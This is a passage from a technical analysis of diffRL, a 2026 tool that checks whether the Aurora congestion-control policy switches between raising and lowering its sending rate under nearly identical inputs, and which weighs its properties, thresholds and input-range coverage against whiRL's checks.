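In 2026, Zangooei and colleagues checked a different property of Aurora. Their tool, diffRL, gives two copies of the policy nearly identical inputs and checks whether one copy raises the rate while the other lowers it. Their network takes a history of three intervals as nine inputs and has 128 units in each hidden layer.

With a history of this length, the two kinds of query link their copies as follows:

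| Query | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| One run through time | (v₁, v₂, v₃) | (v₂, v₃, v₄) |
| Two nearby inputs | (v₁, v₂, v₃) | (v₁ + e₁, v₂ + e₂, v₃ + e₃) |

In the second row, each e changes each statistic by at most 0.01. The second copy shows what Aurora would have done in the same interval, rather than the next one, if its measurements had been slightly different.

The check covered three properties. The first is that Aurora should not switch from raising its rate to lowering it if slightly more packets arrive. The second is that it should not make that switch if the latency ratio falls slightly. The third is that no small change to the inputs should make it switch in either direction.

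Their version of Aurora draws its action from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean computed by the network. They count a switch as a violation only if one mean is at least 0.25 and the other at most −0.25. By their formula, the chance of drawing a positive action from the first copy and a negative one from the second is then at least 48%, although they give it as about 40%. Randomness alone accounts for part of this, since two draws from the same distribution with a mean of 0.25 are positive and then negative 21% of the time.

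A policy can pass one kind of check and fail the other. A policy that always lowers its rate satisfies all three diffRL properties because it never switches direction, but it violates whiRL's property 2. A policy that reacts sharply to a tiny change in delay may fail diffRL's check and still raise its rate often enough to satisfy property 2. Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a constant output would pass their checks but be useless.

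All three properties held over the middle 70% of each input's range but failed over the full range. With nine inputs, the middle 70% of each covers only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of all possible combinations. It also excludes both ends of every range. A link without loss or queueing falls at these ends, because its share of acknowledged packets is as high as possible and its latency ratio is as low as possible. The proofs therefore probably don't cover the excellent conditions under which whiRL found Aurora slowing down.
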